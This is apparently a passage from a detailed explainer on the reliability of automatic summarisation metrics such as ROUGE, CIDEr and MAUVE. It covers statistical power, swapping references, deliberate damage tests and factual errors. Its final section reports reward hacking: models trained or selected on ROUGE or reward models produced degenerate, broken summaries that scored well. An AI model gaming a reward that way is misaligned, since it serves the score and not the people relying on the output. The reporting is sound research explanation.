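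The human rankings can also be unreliable. If two systems are almost equally good, chance may decide which one the raters put first, and even a perfect metric would then often disagree with them. How often this happens depends on the study's statistical power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that language researchers often run experiments with too little power, and that the most typical design for human ratings has too little to detect small differences between models.

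*SummEval* is no exception. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much the quality of its summaries would vary if an expert could rate them without error. The standard deviation was 0.655 points on the five-point scale. For a test with a 5% false positive rate and 95% power, the usual formula is:

ratings per system = 2 × (1.96 + 1.64)² × 0.655² / gap²

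Detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 280 error-free ratings per system, and a gap of 0.1 would take about 1,100, but *SummEval* has only 100 articles. Rating both systems on the same articles should reduce the number of ratings needed, but probably not enough to settle the closest pairs. A near-zero correlation between ROUGE and human ratings could therefore mean that ROUGE is unreliable for close pairs, that the ratings are, or both. Deutsch and colleagues suggest collecting direct comparisons between similar systems instead of rating a wide range of systems.

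### Noise and bias

Wei and Jia used the bootstrap to separate two kinds of error that can make ROUGE scores differ from human judgments, variance and bias. Variance comes from an unlucky sample of articles, so a larger sample reduces it. Bias occurs when ROUGE scores depend on something people don't value, and a larger sample only makes the same wrong result more consistent. A pair of systems counts as biased if the metric usually puts it in the wrong order, whichever articles are sampled.

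They tested ROUGE-4 on the 136 pairs that 17 *SummEval* systems make, using the experts' average over all four dimensions. ROUGE-4 and the experts disagreed on 29.6% of pairs. Bias accounted for 29.4 percentage points and variance for 0.8, while noise in the experts' ratings lowered the total by 0.6. With unlimited articles, ROUGE-4 would still get about 40 of the 136 pairs wrong. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives a lower error of 22.1%, or about 30 pairs.)

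This small contribution from variance is compatible with Deutsch and colleagues' finding that 100 articles give rather unstable rankings. An unusual sample can make a metric put two systems in the wrong order, but it can also correct the order of a pair that the metric usually gets wrong. Across many pairs these changes partly cancel, so the ranking can change a good deal while the total number of errors stays about the same.

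Wei and Jia found that in machine translation, low variance can make a metric more accurate than a small human study. BERTScore was as accurate there as 600 human judgements per system. On *SummEval*, no metric came close to the experts' accuracy, however few expert judgements the researchers used.

The analysis assumes that the human ratings are right on average. If all the experts favour copied text, that preference becomes part of the "true" ranking, and a metric that doesn't score copied text higher looks biased.

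### When fifty articles are enough

Other researchers have reached much more encouraging conclusions about small test sets. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, compared two language models, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM, on the news datasets CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Newsroom. They drew 1,000 samples of each size, from five articles up to the whole set. With 25 to 50 articles, it was already clear which model won on the full set of 10,000 or more.

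Shaib and colleagues also added GPT-4 and paid freelancers to rank the three models' summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. They report that no sample of 50 reversed the overall preference between any two models. This is plausible for GPT-4 and StableLM on CNN/DailyMail, where people preferred GPT-4's summary for 79% of articles, but hard to believe for StableLM and FlanT5, where the split was 54% to 46%. If each article counts as one vote, a lead that narrow should reverse by chance in about a quarter of samples of 50.

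People's preferences also depended on the question they were asked. StableLM lost heavily to GPT-4 overall but won when people chose the summary that best captured the main details. Across three datasets, three pairs of models and four questions, ROUGE-1 scores on 50 articles favored the same model as people did in 28 of 36 comparisons (78%).

A simulation also suggests that weak metrics can often identify the better of two systems. In *Characterizing the Confidence of Large Language Model-Based Automatic Evaluation Metrics*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) modelled an LLM judge, a language model that rates summaries. They generated artificial quality scores for two systems, based on the content-unit scores in RoSE, and added random error to control how weakly the judge's ratings correlated with the true scores. With a correlation of only 0.2 and 100 summaries per system, the judge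 gave the better system the higher average rating about 80% of the time.

That result is for a gap of 0.10, meaning that one system conveys ten percentage points more of the reference's content units than the other. Stureborg and colleagues call this gap substantial. The 12 CNN/DailyMail systems in RoSE ranged from 36.4% to 44.6%, so even the best and worst were only 8.2 points apart.

In a model of this kind, confidence depends on a simple product:

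gap × correlation × √(number of documents)

Halving the gap therefore requires four times as many documents. Neighbouring systems in the RoSE ranking were 0.75 percentage points apart on average. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 would need about 18,000 documents, instead of 100, to be right 80% of the time at that distance.

Research on other tasks shows the same effect. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a dataset for testing programs that extract tables from documents, has a test set of 7,680 pages. Random samples of 63 pages put about 90% of all pairs of models in the same order as the full set, but only 67% of pairs ranked next to each other. Fewer than 1% of the samples reproduced the complete ranking.

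These findings are compatible with those of Deutsch and colleagues. Fifty documents are enough to separate systems that differ greatly, but thousands may be needed to separate systems as similar as most published ones.

The simulation also leaves out bias that differs between systems. An error that raises every system's score equally cancels out in a comparison, and random errors average out over many documents. ROUGE's bias toward copied text doesn't cancel or average out, because some systems copy much more than others. The simulation's confidence levels therefore can't be applied directly to ROUGE.

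### Ten test sets of scientific papers

Direct evidence on how much NIST and CIDEr vary for summaries is rare. *Investigating Metric Diversity for Evaluating Long Document Summarisation* (Yang and Wan, 2022) provides some, using LongSumm, a shared task in which systems summarise scientific papers and the references come from technical blogs. The official evaluation had a single test set. Yang and Wan drew ten random test sets of 22 papers each from the public data and ran five systems on every set, with summaries of up to 600 words. The table gives each system's average score and the standard deviation across the ten sets. The first three systems are extractive and the last two abstractive.

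| System | ROUGE-1 F1 | NIST | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaRuNNer | 0.421 ± 0.024 | 3.30 ± 0.23 | 0.012 ± 0.014 |
| DGCNN | 0.398 ± 0.024 | 3.34 ± 0.25 | 0.014 ± 0.018 |
| BERTSum-Multi | 0.420 ± 0.020 | 3.40 ± 0.21 | 0.014 ± 0.022 |
| BART | 0.425 ± 0.025 | 2.39 ± 0.56 | 0.017 ± 0.019 |
| Bigbird-Pegasus | 0.344 ± 0.016 | 2.03 ± 0.41 | 0.006 ± 0.010 |

CIDEr's standard deviation was larger than its average for every system. The scores were also close to zero, probably because of CIDEr-D's length penalty. With scores like these, one set of 22 papers provides almost no evidence about which system is better.

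NIST was steadier for the extractive systems, but their scores differed by at most 0.1, about half a standard deviation. BART scored far below them on NIST, although it had the highest average on ROUGE-1. BART may have written shorter summaries, which NIST penalises heavily. Summaries made by copying a paper's first three sentences scored 0.17 on ROUGE-1 and 0.0000 on NIST. NIST and CIDEr take their weights from the test set, so changes in the weights may also cause some of their variation.

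The order of the systems differed from the published one. By ROUGE-L, DGCNN fell from best to worst of the three extractive systems, and BART overtook Bigbird-Pegasus. Yang and Wan suspect that the choice of test set is partly responsible. That can't fully explain the change in BART's ROUGE-1 F1, which rose from a published 0.11 to 0.42. The increase is about 12 times the standard deviation across test sets, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the model's setup. Yang and Wan report that only the differences measured by BERTScore and METEOR, a metric that also matches synonyms, were statistically significant.

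### Comparing two systems on 50 and 5,000 documents

The standard deviations in the table exaggerate the uncertainty about which system is better, because a test set that happens to contain difficult papers lowers every system's score but leaves the gaps between systems largely unchanged. *PreSumm* (2025), a study of which documents are hard to summarise, found that systems in RoSE tended to do well and badly on the same documents. The average tau between two systems' content-unit scores was 0.446.

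A paired comparison subtracts one system's score from the other's on each document and analyses only the differences. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that pairing was generally more efficient on six machine translation datasets. Pairing works for any metric that scores individual summaries, which excludes MAUVE.

Suppose each system's ROUGE-1 scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across documents, which is close to what Yang and Wan's figures imply, and the two systems' scores correlate at 0.5. The variance of the differences is then:

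10² + 10² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10 = 100

The differences therefore have a standard deviation of 10 points. Without pairing, it would be 14.1, and the comparison would need twice as many documents for the same precision. With n documents, the margin of error for the average difference is 1.96 × 10 / √n.

| True gap in ROUGE-1 | Documents | Margin of error | Chance of the right order | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
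| 0.5 | 50 | ±2.8 | 64% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | ±0.28 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 5 | 50 | ±2.8 | over 99.9% | 94% |

"Right order" here means the order on an unlimited number of documents, not the order people would choose. For a typical published gain of half a point, a test on 50 documents finds the right order only slightly more often than chance. If the observed gain were exactly half a point, the interval would be −2.3 to 3.3 with 50 documents and 0.22 to 0.78 with 5,000. A gap of 5 points is as easy to detect with 50 documents as a gap of 0.5 is with 5,000, which is why Shaib and colleagues could find a winner so quickly.

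About 3,100 documents would give 80% power to detect the half-point gap. For comparison, Card and colleagues estimate that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a one-point BLEU difference.

The result from 5,000 documents is statistically significant, but *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, warns that a significant difference isn't necessarily important in practice and recommends reporting the effect size as well. Here the effect size is 0.05, because half a point is 0.05 standard deviations of the per-document differences. If those differences follow a bell curve, the winning system scores higher on only about 52% of documents.

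Suppose the winner, A, copies more than B, and this adds one point to its ROUGE-1 score without improving its summaries. Without that point, B would lead by 0.5. With 5,000 test documents, A would score significantly higher almost every time, which would be the wrong result. B would score higher 36% of the time with 50 documents, so the smaller test would be right more often, but only by chance.

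Human ratings of some of the documents can correct this. Gao and colleagues combine the two kinds of score as follows:

estimate = λ × average metric difference on unrated documents + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on rated documents

The number λ converts metric points into rating points. Say that people rate both systems' summaries of 200 of the 5,000 documents, and that λ is 0.02. On those 200, A leads by 0.9 ROUGE-1 points, but people rate B higher by 0.10. On the other 4,800, A leads by 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. The estimate is:

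0.02 × 0.5 + (−0.10 − 0.02 × 0.9) = −0.108

The negative sign means that B is better. The ROUGE adjustment changes the human result only slightly, correcting for the 200 rated documents having suited A a little more than the rest did. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased relative to the human ratings, however biased the metric is.

The number of ratings this saves depends on the metric. When there are many more unrated documents than rated ones, the share saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences on individual documents. A correlation of 0.5 would save about 25% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 about 9%. Gao and colleagues tested the method on translation, so it is still unknown how many ratings ROUGE would save for summaries.

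## Experiments that change the reference or damage the summary

Resampling the articles shows how much the results depend on the choice of documents, but it doesn't change the references. Researchers have also kept the documents fixed and swapped the references, or deliberately damaged a decent summary. With a reliable metric, replacing one good reference with another should barely change the ranking of systems, and damaging a summary should lower its score.

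### One reference or another

Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, used three collections in which several people had summarised each document:

- *SummEval*: 100 news articles with 11 references each, one scraped and ten commissioned.
- GUMSum: 48 documents from 12 genres, with five references each.
- DUC 2004: 489 news articles, most with four references of at most 75 characters.

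Four language models (Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) summarised every document. For *SummEval*, the researchers added the 16 older systems that experts had rated. They drew one reference at random for each document, scored every system against those references and ranked the systems by average score. They did this 100 times, then calculated Kendall's tau between every pair of rankings. The table gives the averages and includes BLEURT, a language model trained on human ratings.

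| Metric | SummEval, 20 systems | GUMSum, 4 systems | DUC 2004, 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.51 means that about 47 pairs change order under ROUGE-1 when the references change, compared with about 13 under BLEURT. Some ROUGE-1 rankings were even slightly negatively correlated with each other. Casola and colleagues recommend against overlap metrics when a dataset has only one reference per document, as is usual.

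DUC 2004 is the exception, which the researchers suspect is due to its very short summaries, but the gaps between the systems may matter more. With all the references, the four language models' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 37.4 to 47.7 on DUC 2004 but only from 35.9 to 37.5 on *SummEval*, and DUC 2004 has nearly five times as many documents. The BERTScore results also fit this explanation. On DUC 2004, two pairs of models had almost equal BERTScores (89.96 and 89.87, 91.27 and 91.15). If the order within those two pairs were random and the order within the other four never changed, the average tau would be 4/6 = 0.67, close to the 0.71 in the table.

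Much of the instability therefore arises because closely matched systems are, as usual, hard to rank. It should also shrink as the test set grows, because each draw mixes different writers' work at random and the effects of chance average out over many documents. Redrawing the references this way for all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail articles would probably change few places in the ranking.

A larger test set can't remove a stylistic habit shared by all the references, though, and scraped references come from one source with one house style. When Casola and colleagues scored the scraped *SummEval* references against the ten commissioned ones, as if they were a system's output, the overlap metrics ranked them below every real system, with a single exception.

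Good summaries of the same document can score very differently. When the researchers scored each human summary in *SummEval* against the other human summaries of the same document, the best and worst of the 11 were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. The systems' summaries of one document spanned less than 20 points, and those of the four language models spanned much less. This comparison is rough because the human and system summaries were scored against slightly different sets of references, and the scraped reference probably widens the human range. Still, the human summaries averaged only 28.5 ROUGE-L points, although the test uses them as examples of good summaries.

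### More references

With several references, a researcher can use a summary's highest ROUGE score or average the scores. Casola and colleagues found that the highest score was less stable. A likely reason is that it depends only on the closest reference. On *SummEval*, ROUGE rankings needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore's were with one. When scores were averaged over more than three references, ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore.

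Five to ten references may be too few, because the draws overlap. Two draws of ten references from the same 11 share at least nine, so their rankings would agree well even under a poor metric. Finding out how many references a new test set needs would require a larger pool.

With more references, the metrics' scores for individual summaries also correlated better with the *SummEval* experts' ratings. Kryściński and colleagues had found no benefit from the same extra references, but they used ratings from crowd workers. At system level, correlations with the experts also tended to rise, except when ROUGE kept only the highest score.

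The benefit of adding references disappeared on newer summaries. Casola and colleagues hired three master's students in computational linguistics to rate the GUMSum summaries, some written by language models and some by people, without knowing which were which. For individual summaries by the language models, the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings, and adding references left the correlations unchanged or slightly lower.

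The ratings may be partly responsible. The four models' averages lay between 4.07 and 4.82 out of 5 on every dimension, so the metrics had few differences in quality to detect. The students also rated the human summaries about the same as the models' (4.22 for relevance, against 4.07 to 4.26). If the references are no better than the summaries under test, there is little reason to expect a summary closer to them to be better.

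Hiring more writers is expensive, so Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 create the extra references by rewriting each human reference in ten ways, for instance by changing the sentence structure, voice or formality. They scored each summary against all 11 versions and kept the highest score. On *SummEval*, this raised nearly all the correlations between expert ratings and six metrics, including ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The researchers tested CIDEr only on image captions, where it also improved.

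Tang and colleagues also compared using the highest score with averaging the scores. For translations from Chinese to English, the rewrites raised six metrics' average tau with human ratings by 0.029 when the highest score counted and lowered it by 0.011 when the scores were averaged. This needn't contradict Casola and colleagues. All the rewrites carry the same content, so a correct translation should closely match one of them but need not resemble the other ten. References by different people vary in content, so a close match with one may be luck. For summaries with several human references, averaging looks like the safer choice.

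Rewriting also can't fix a poor selection of facts. It could have raised the score of the true paraphrase in the court example, but if a reference leaves out the most important fact, all ten rewrites will too. Tang and colleagues warn that rewriting technical terms in fields such as finance and biomedicine may introduce mistakes. In their check, GPT-3.5 classified 94.6% of the rewrites as keeping the original meaning, but a GPT-3.5 model had also written them.

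Another objection, from Casola and colleagues, is that machine-written references could introduce a bias, because language models' summaries vary less than people's and follow patterns of their own. For example, a system built on the model that wrote the references might match them because its phrasing is similar. Tang and colleagues' correlations can't rule this out, because the *SummEval* systems are all older than GPT-3.5.

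### Spoiling a good summary

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged good texts in 18 ways, which included deleting articles and prepositions, reversing the order of sentences, negating statements, swapping names and cutting off endings. They applied most kinds of damage at several levels of severity, and a metric failed if its score did not keep falling as the damage increased. For summarisation, they damaged the scraped references for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and scored the results against ten commissioned references per article.

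The study tested ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Both passed most of the tests but failed those in which the researchers altered punctuation or cut words off the end of the summary. ROUGE-2 also fell very little when the researchers reordered sentences, as expected of a score that compares only neighbouring words.

Cutting the end off can raise an F1 score because precision may gain more than recall loses. Suppose a summary and its reference both have 60 words. The summary's first 40 words contain 24 matches and its last 20 contain only 4. Its recall and precision are both 28/60, so F1 is 0.467. Without the last 20 words, recall falls to 24/60 = 0.40 but precision rises to 24/40 = 0.60:

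F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.48

The summary scores higher with a third of its text removed. He et al. found this pattern in BERTScore's precision and recall, and suggest that different people's summaries of an article are more alike at the start than at the end. They advise reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight.

The test is a little unfair to the metrics because the "good" summaries were scraped highlights. Some may end with a stray advert, and cutting it would improve the summary.

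A metric passed a test if its score fell by any amount, so passing means less than it may seem to. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L passed the negation test, but they could still have scored a summary that states the opposite of the truth above a true one in different words. He and colleagues point out that BLEU passed all their translation tests even though newer metrics agree better with human judgments.

ROUGE's dependence on a human reference was an advantage in one test, which compared ordinary summaries with a text that said only that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval, a metric that asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave the ordinary summaries an average of 0.864 and this text 0.905. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 for the ordinary summaries to 0.126 for the text.

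### Damage at the start, middle or end

To test MAUVE, He and colleagues took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 256 tokens, used half as the human sample and damaged the other half by either shuffling ten consecutive tokens or replacing them with random ones. MAUVE normally gets its embeddings from GPT-2, but the researchers also tried two other language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
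|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

With the standard GPT-2 embeddings, gibberish at the start of every text lowered the score by 1.3%, and the same gibberish at the end lowered it by 99.4%. Two of the damaged collections scored 0.949 and 0.943, within the range that chance produces for undamaged samples of this size.

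MAUVE's embedding comes from the last token, and GPT-2 gives most weight to the tokens just before the one it is processing. RoBERTa's attention reaches much further, but MAUVE still failed with both models when sentences other than the last switched places, while it passed with ELECTRA.

He and colleagues recommend using ELECTRA for MAUVE, which also gave the best agreement with existing human ratings of GPT-2's web text. The correlations with ELECTRA were 0.976 for how human-like the text was (0.952 with GPT-2), 0.857 for how interesting it was (0.738) and 0.976 for how sensible it was (0.881). The lead on human-likeness is again no larger than the effect of a single swap in the ranking. With ELECTRA, MAUVE also dropped steeply over small faults such as missing articles.

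Kornhardt and colleagues reproduced MAUVE's insensitivity to damage at the start of texts. When they averaged GPT-2's internal states over all the tokens instead of using the last one, MAUVE responded to early damage, but too strongly. The score was already close to zero with meaningless marker tokens inserted at a rate of 10%, so it couldn't separate moderate damage from severe.

Neither study used summaries. A 50-word summary is much shorter than these paragraphs, so its opening is closer to the last token and the weakness might be smaller. Anyone who uses MAUVE on summaries could check this by scrambling the first ten words of each one and recomputing the score.

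### False statements made on purpose

Readers can spot random tokens more easily than one wrong fact in a fluent sentence. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that matches in the rest of the summary can outweigh such an error. If a 50-word summary shares 25 words with a 50-word reference, replacing one shared word with a wrong one lowers ROUGE-1 from 0.50 to 0.48. That two-point drop is very small compared with the 35-point gap between the best and worst human summaries of one article.

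Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, measured the effect by inserting up to three errors into reference summaries, using 500 from each of three datasets. Some errors put in a wrong name or other entity. The others included changes of verb tense, negation and sentiment, according to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024). These are the scores for CNN/DailyMail, on a 100-point scale:

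| Errors inserted | ROUGE-1, entities | ROUGE-1, other errors | ROUGE-2, entities | ROUGE-2, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.33 | 14.33 | 8.08 | 8.08 |
| Up to 1 | 14.11 | 14.37 | 7.78 | 7.91 |
| Up to 2 | 13.95 | 14.38 | 7.55 | 7.75 |
| Up to 3 | 13.82 | 14.38 | 7.35 | 7.62 |

Putting up to three wrong entities in a summary lowered ROUGE-1 by half a point. That is only 6% of the drop from replacing the summary with one of an unrelated article, which scored 5.85. Other kinds of error raised ROUGE-1 slightly. ROUGE-L behaved the same way, and both scores also rose on XSum. On a third dataset, of chat conversations, every kind of error lowered every version of ROUGE.

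An untouched reference would score 100 against itself, so Gabriel and colleagues evidently compared the summaries with the source articles. That probably explains why the scores rose, since an inserted "not" adds a word that also occurs somewhere in a long article. Researchers usually compare summaries with a reference, which often wouldn't contain the added word, so precision would fall slightly. The experiment is good evidence that ROUGE against the source can't detect factual errors, but weaker evidence about ROUGE against a reference.

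No comparable experiment exists for NIST or CIDEr on summaries, but CIDEr's formula suggests that some errors would affect its score more than others. In a test set of 1,000 documents, a name that occurs in the references for only one has a weight of ln 1,000 = 6.91. If "not" occurs in the references for 200, its weight is ln 5 = 1.61. Replacing the right name would therefore lower the single-word similarity noticeably, but adding a "not" would hardly change it. Both changes would lower the similarity for longer n-grams, because each breaks up sequences that matched before.

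### False statements that systems made

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examines errors that systems made on their own. Three trained annotators read four systems' summaries of 500 XSum articles and marked every passage that the article did not support. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries contained at least one passage that the annotators agreed was unsupported. Most of these passages added information from outside the article, and when annotators checked such additions against other sources, more than 90% were wrong.

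One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the vote to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary by a system called PTGEN began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The party, the first name and the result are all wrong, yet the summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, far above PTGEN's average of 30.0. The best system's summary, which correctly said that Goldsmith would contest the election, scored 66.7. ROUGE-1 ranked the two summaries correctly, but nobody could tell from a score of 45.7 that almost everything in PTGEN's summary was false.

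Across all the summaries, the Spearman correlation with faithfulness was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. It was 0.43 for an entailment classifier, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

BERTS2S, the only one of the four systems that started from a pretrained language model, had the highest average ROUGE-1 score and the largest share of faithful summaries. Among the other three, systems with higher ROUGE-1 scores had smaller shares of faithful summaries, though the ROUGE differences were too small to be significant. Their average scores were 30.0, 30.9 and 32.3, and the corresponding shares of faithful summaries were 24.7%, 21.5% and 20.7%. ROUGE-1 therefore put three pairs of systems in the right order and reversed the other three, giving a tau of 0.

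Annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of XSum's references, which is part of the problem. For example, the London reference mentions the year 2016, but the article doesn't. A system that guesses the year therefore gains a match that a system keeping to the article would miss.

Maynez and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Some loss was likely because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BERTS2S. But a developer who relied on ROUGE alone would have rejected the more faithful set of summaries.

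### Which errors lower ROUGE

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted real errors by type. Three crowd workers judged each sentence of 2,250 summaries from nine combinations of system and dataset. They found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. 91% of workers agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual.

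Pagnoni and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove the average differences between systems and between datasets, including differences in how much systems copy. The remaining correlation shows whether ROUGE can identify the faulty summaries within one system's output. The partial Pearson correlation was 0.14 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for ROUGE-2 and 0.13 for ROUGE-L. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in factuality. Metrics built to detect factual errors weren't much better, and the highest correlation was 0.27, for BERTScore precision computed against the article.

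The researchers left out one broad type of error at a time and recalculated the correlations to see which types affected them. ROUGE-L's small correlation came mainly from sentences that could not be verified against the article, such as invented additions, whose words are often missing from the reference too. Its correlation was negative for errors in who did what, when or where. A summary with such an error can use the right words in the wrong relation, as in "the man bit the dog" when the dog bit the man.

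After testing the metrics on inserted errors, Gabriel and colleagues likewise checked them on 500 real summaries, half from XSum and half of conversations. None of the ROUGE versions correlated significantly with the annotated errors. ROUGE-1's correlations were 0.07 and 0.01, while a useful metric's would have been clearly negative.

When a researcher inserts an error by changing one word and nothing else, any change in the score must come from that word. Summaries with real errors also differ from accurate ones in length, content and amount of copying, so a correlation between score and accuracy reflects all of these together. But inserted errors may be unlike the ones that systems make. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) say in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that the two rarely match, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their own artificial damage covers real errors poorly. For ROUGE,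 a good score is almost no evidence that a summary is accurate. Both kinds of evidence support this conclusion, which makes it firmer than either could alone.

Builders of later benchmarks have created artificial errors more carefully. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* describes work in which people correct faulty references with as few edits as possible, or check whether each edit makes the summary false.

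The annotated errors are also old. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) reports that nine metrics designed to detect factual errors generally did worse on summaries by the best systems of the time than on those by older systems, and it suggests adding summaries by large language models to the benchmark. The ROUGE results above come from even older systems, many of which made cruder mistakes. When a newer model gets one date wrong in an otherwise accurate summary, the error affects an overlap metric's score even less.

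## What happens when systems are trained or selected on the score

Researchers who test a metric by damaging summaries by hand have to guess which faults it will miss. Training a system to raise its score on the metric exposes such faults automatically, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the summary. A metric's scores can therefore match human judgments on ordinary summaries but stop matching them once developers optimise for the metric.

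Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, describe two requirements for a metric. The first is that captions people consider good get high scores, and the second is that no other captions do. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that captions mention, met only the first. A captioning model trained on SPICE described a photograph of a fire engine as "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and then listed more buses and streets. A correlation study would probably miss this weakness, because ordinary systems don't write such captions.

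### Training a summariser on ROUGE

Developers usually train a summariser to predict each word of a reference from the words before it. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole summaries and learns from their scores. For each article, their model wrote one summary by always choosing the likeliest word and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. The training then minimised:

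loss = (ROUGE-L of likeliest summary − ROUGE-L of random summary) × log probability of random summary

If the most likely summary scores 0.35 and the random one scores 0.40, the difference is negative, so training makes the random summary more probable. If the random summary scores 0.30 instead, training makes it less probable.

A third version minimised a weighted sum of this loss and the usual word-prediction loss, to keep the writing natural. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10. The ROUGE scores below are for the whole test set.

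| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the summaries that human raters judged worst. It scored 2.9 ROUGE-1 points higher than training on word prediction, nearly six times the typical lead that Deutsch and colleagues found in published papers, but its readability rating was 2.6 points lower. Training on both raised ROUGE less and produced the highest-rated summaries, though their lead of about 0.3 rating points over word prediction is much less certain than the fall in readability from training on ROUGE-L alone.

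The usual fault was a string of short, broken sentences near the end. In a summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix, the model trained only on ROUGE-L wrote "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and finished with single words such as "And". This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the summaries from word prediction and combined training scored 42 and 44. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a stray name or preposition can add a match without belonging to a sentence. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but those summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

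Chen and Bansal (2018) tried another solution in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*. They used reinforcement learning only to choose sentences from the article, and a separate model, which the reward didn't affect, rewrote them. They report that this avoided the fluency problems Paulus and colleagues had found.

### Choosing the best of many summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE by using it to select summaries, without training a model on it. A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote N summaries of each Reddit post, for values of N up to 2,048, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with reward models, language models trained to predict which of two summaries people will prefer. Raters then compared the chosen summaries with the references.

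Choosing the candidate summary with the highest ROUGE score did not consistently improve quality. Human approval peaked at a smaller number of candidates (N) than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Beyond that peak, adding candidates made the chosen summaries worse.

This is a mild form of optimisation, because every candidate is something the model would write anyway. The researchers measure how far a method moves a model from its original behaviour by the KL divergence, which for the best of N is:

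ln N − (N − 1) / N

For N = 2,048 this is 6.6. They also trained models directly on a reward, and one of those reached about 250.

ROUGE also can't measure improvement beyond the reference. An exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, but raters comparing the two would have no reason to prefer either, so maximizing ROUGE would give a preference rate of 50%. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. *SLiC-HF* (2023), a paper on training with human preferences, makes the same point about scores such as ROUGE in general.

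ROUGE also became less informative as models improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their supervised models, ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time. For pairs from a model trained on human preferences, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, or chance level, while their reward models agreed with raters 62% of the time.

Reward models also become unreliable when summarizers are trained too heavily against them. Light training against an earlier version of the reward model improved the summaries, but with heavy training, reward eventually became negatively correlated with human preference. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an account of the same project, includes an over-trained model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing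 gymnastics hobby".

So ROUGE isn't unusual in having a breaking point. In this experiment it broke sooner, after bringing less improvement.

### CIDEr as the reward

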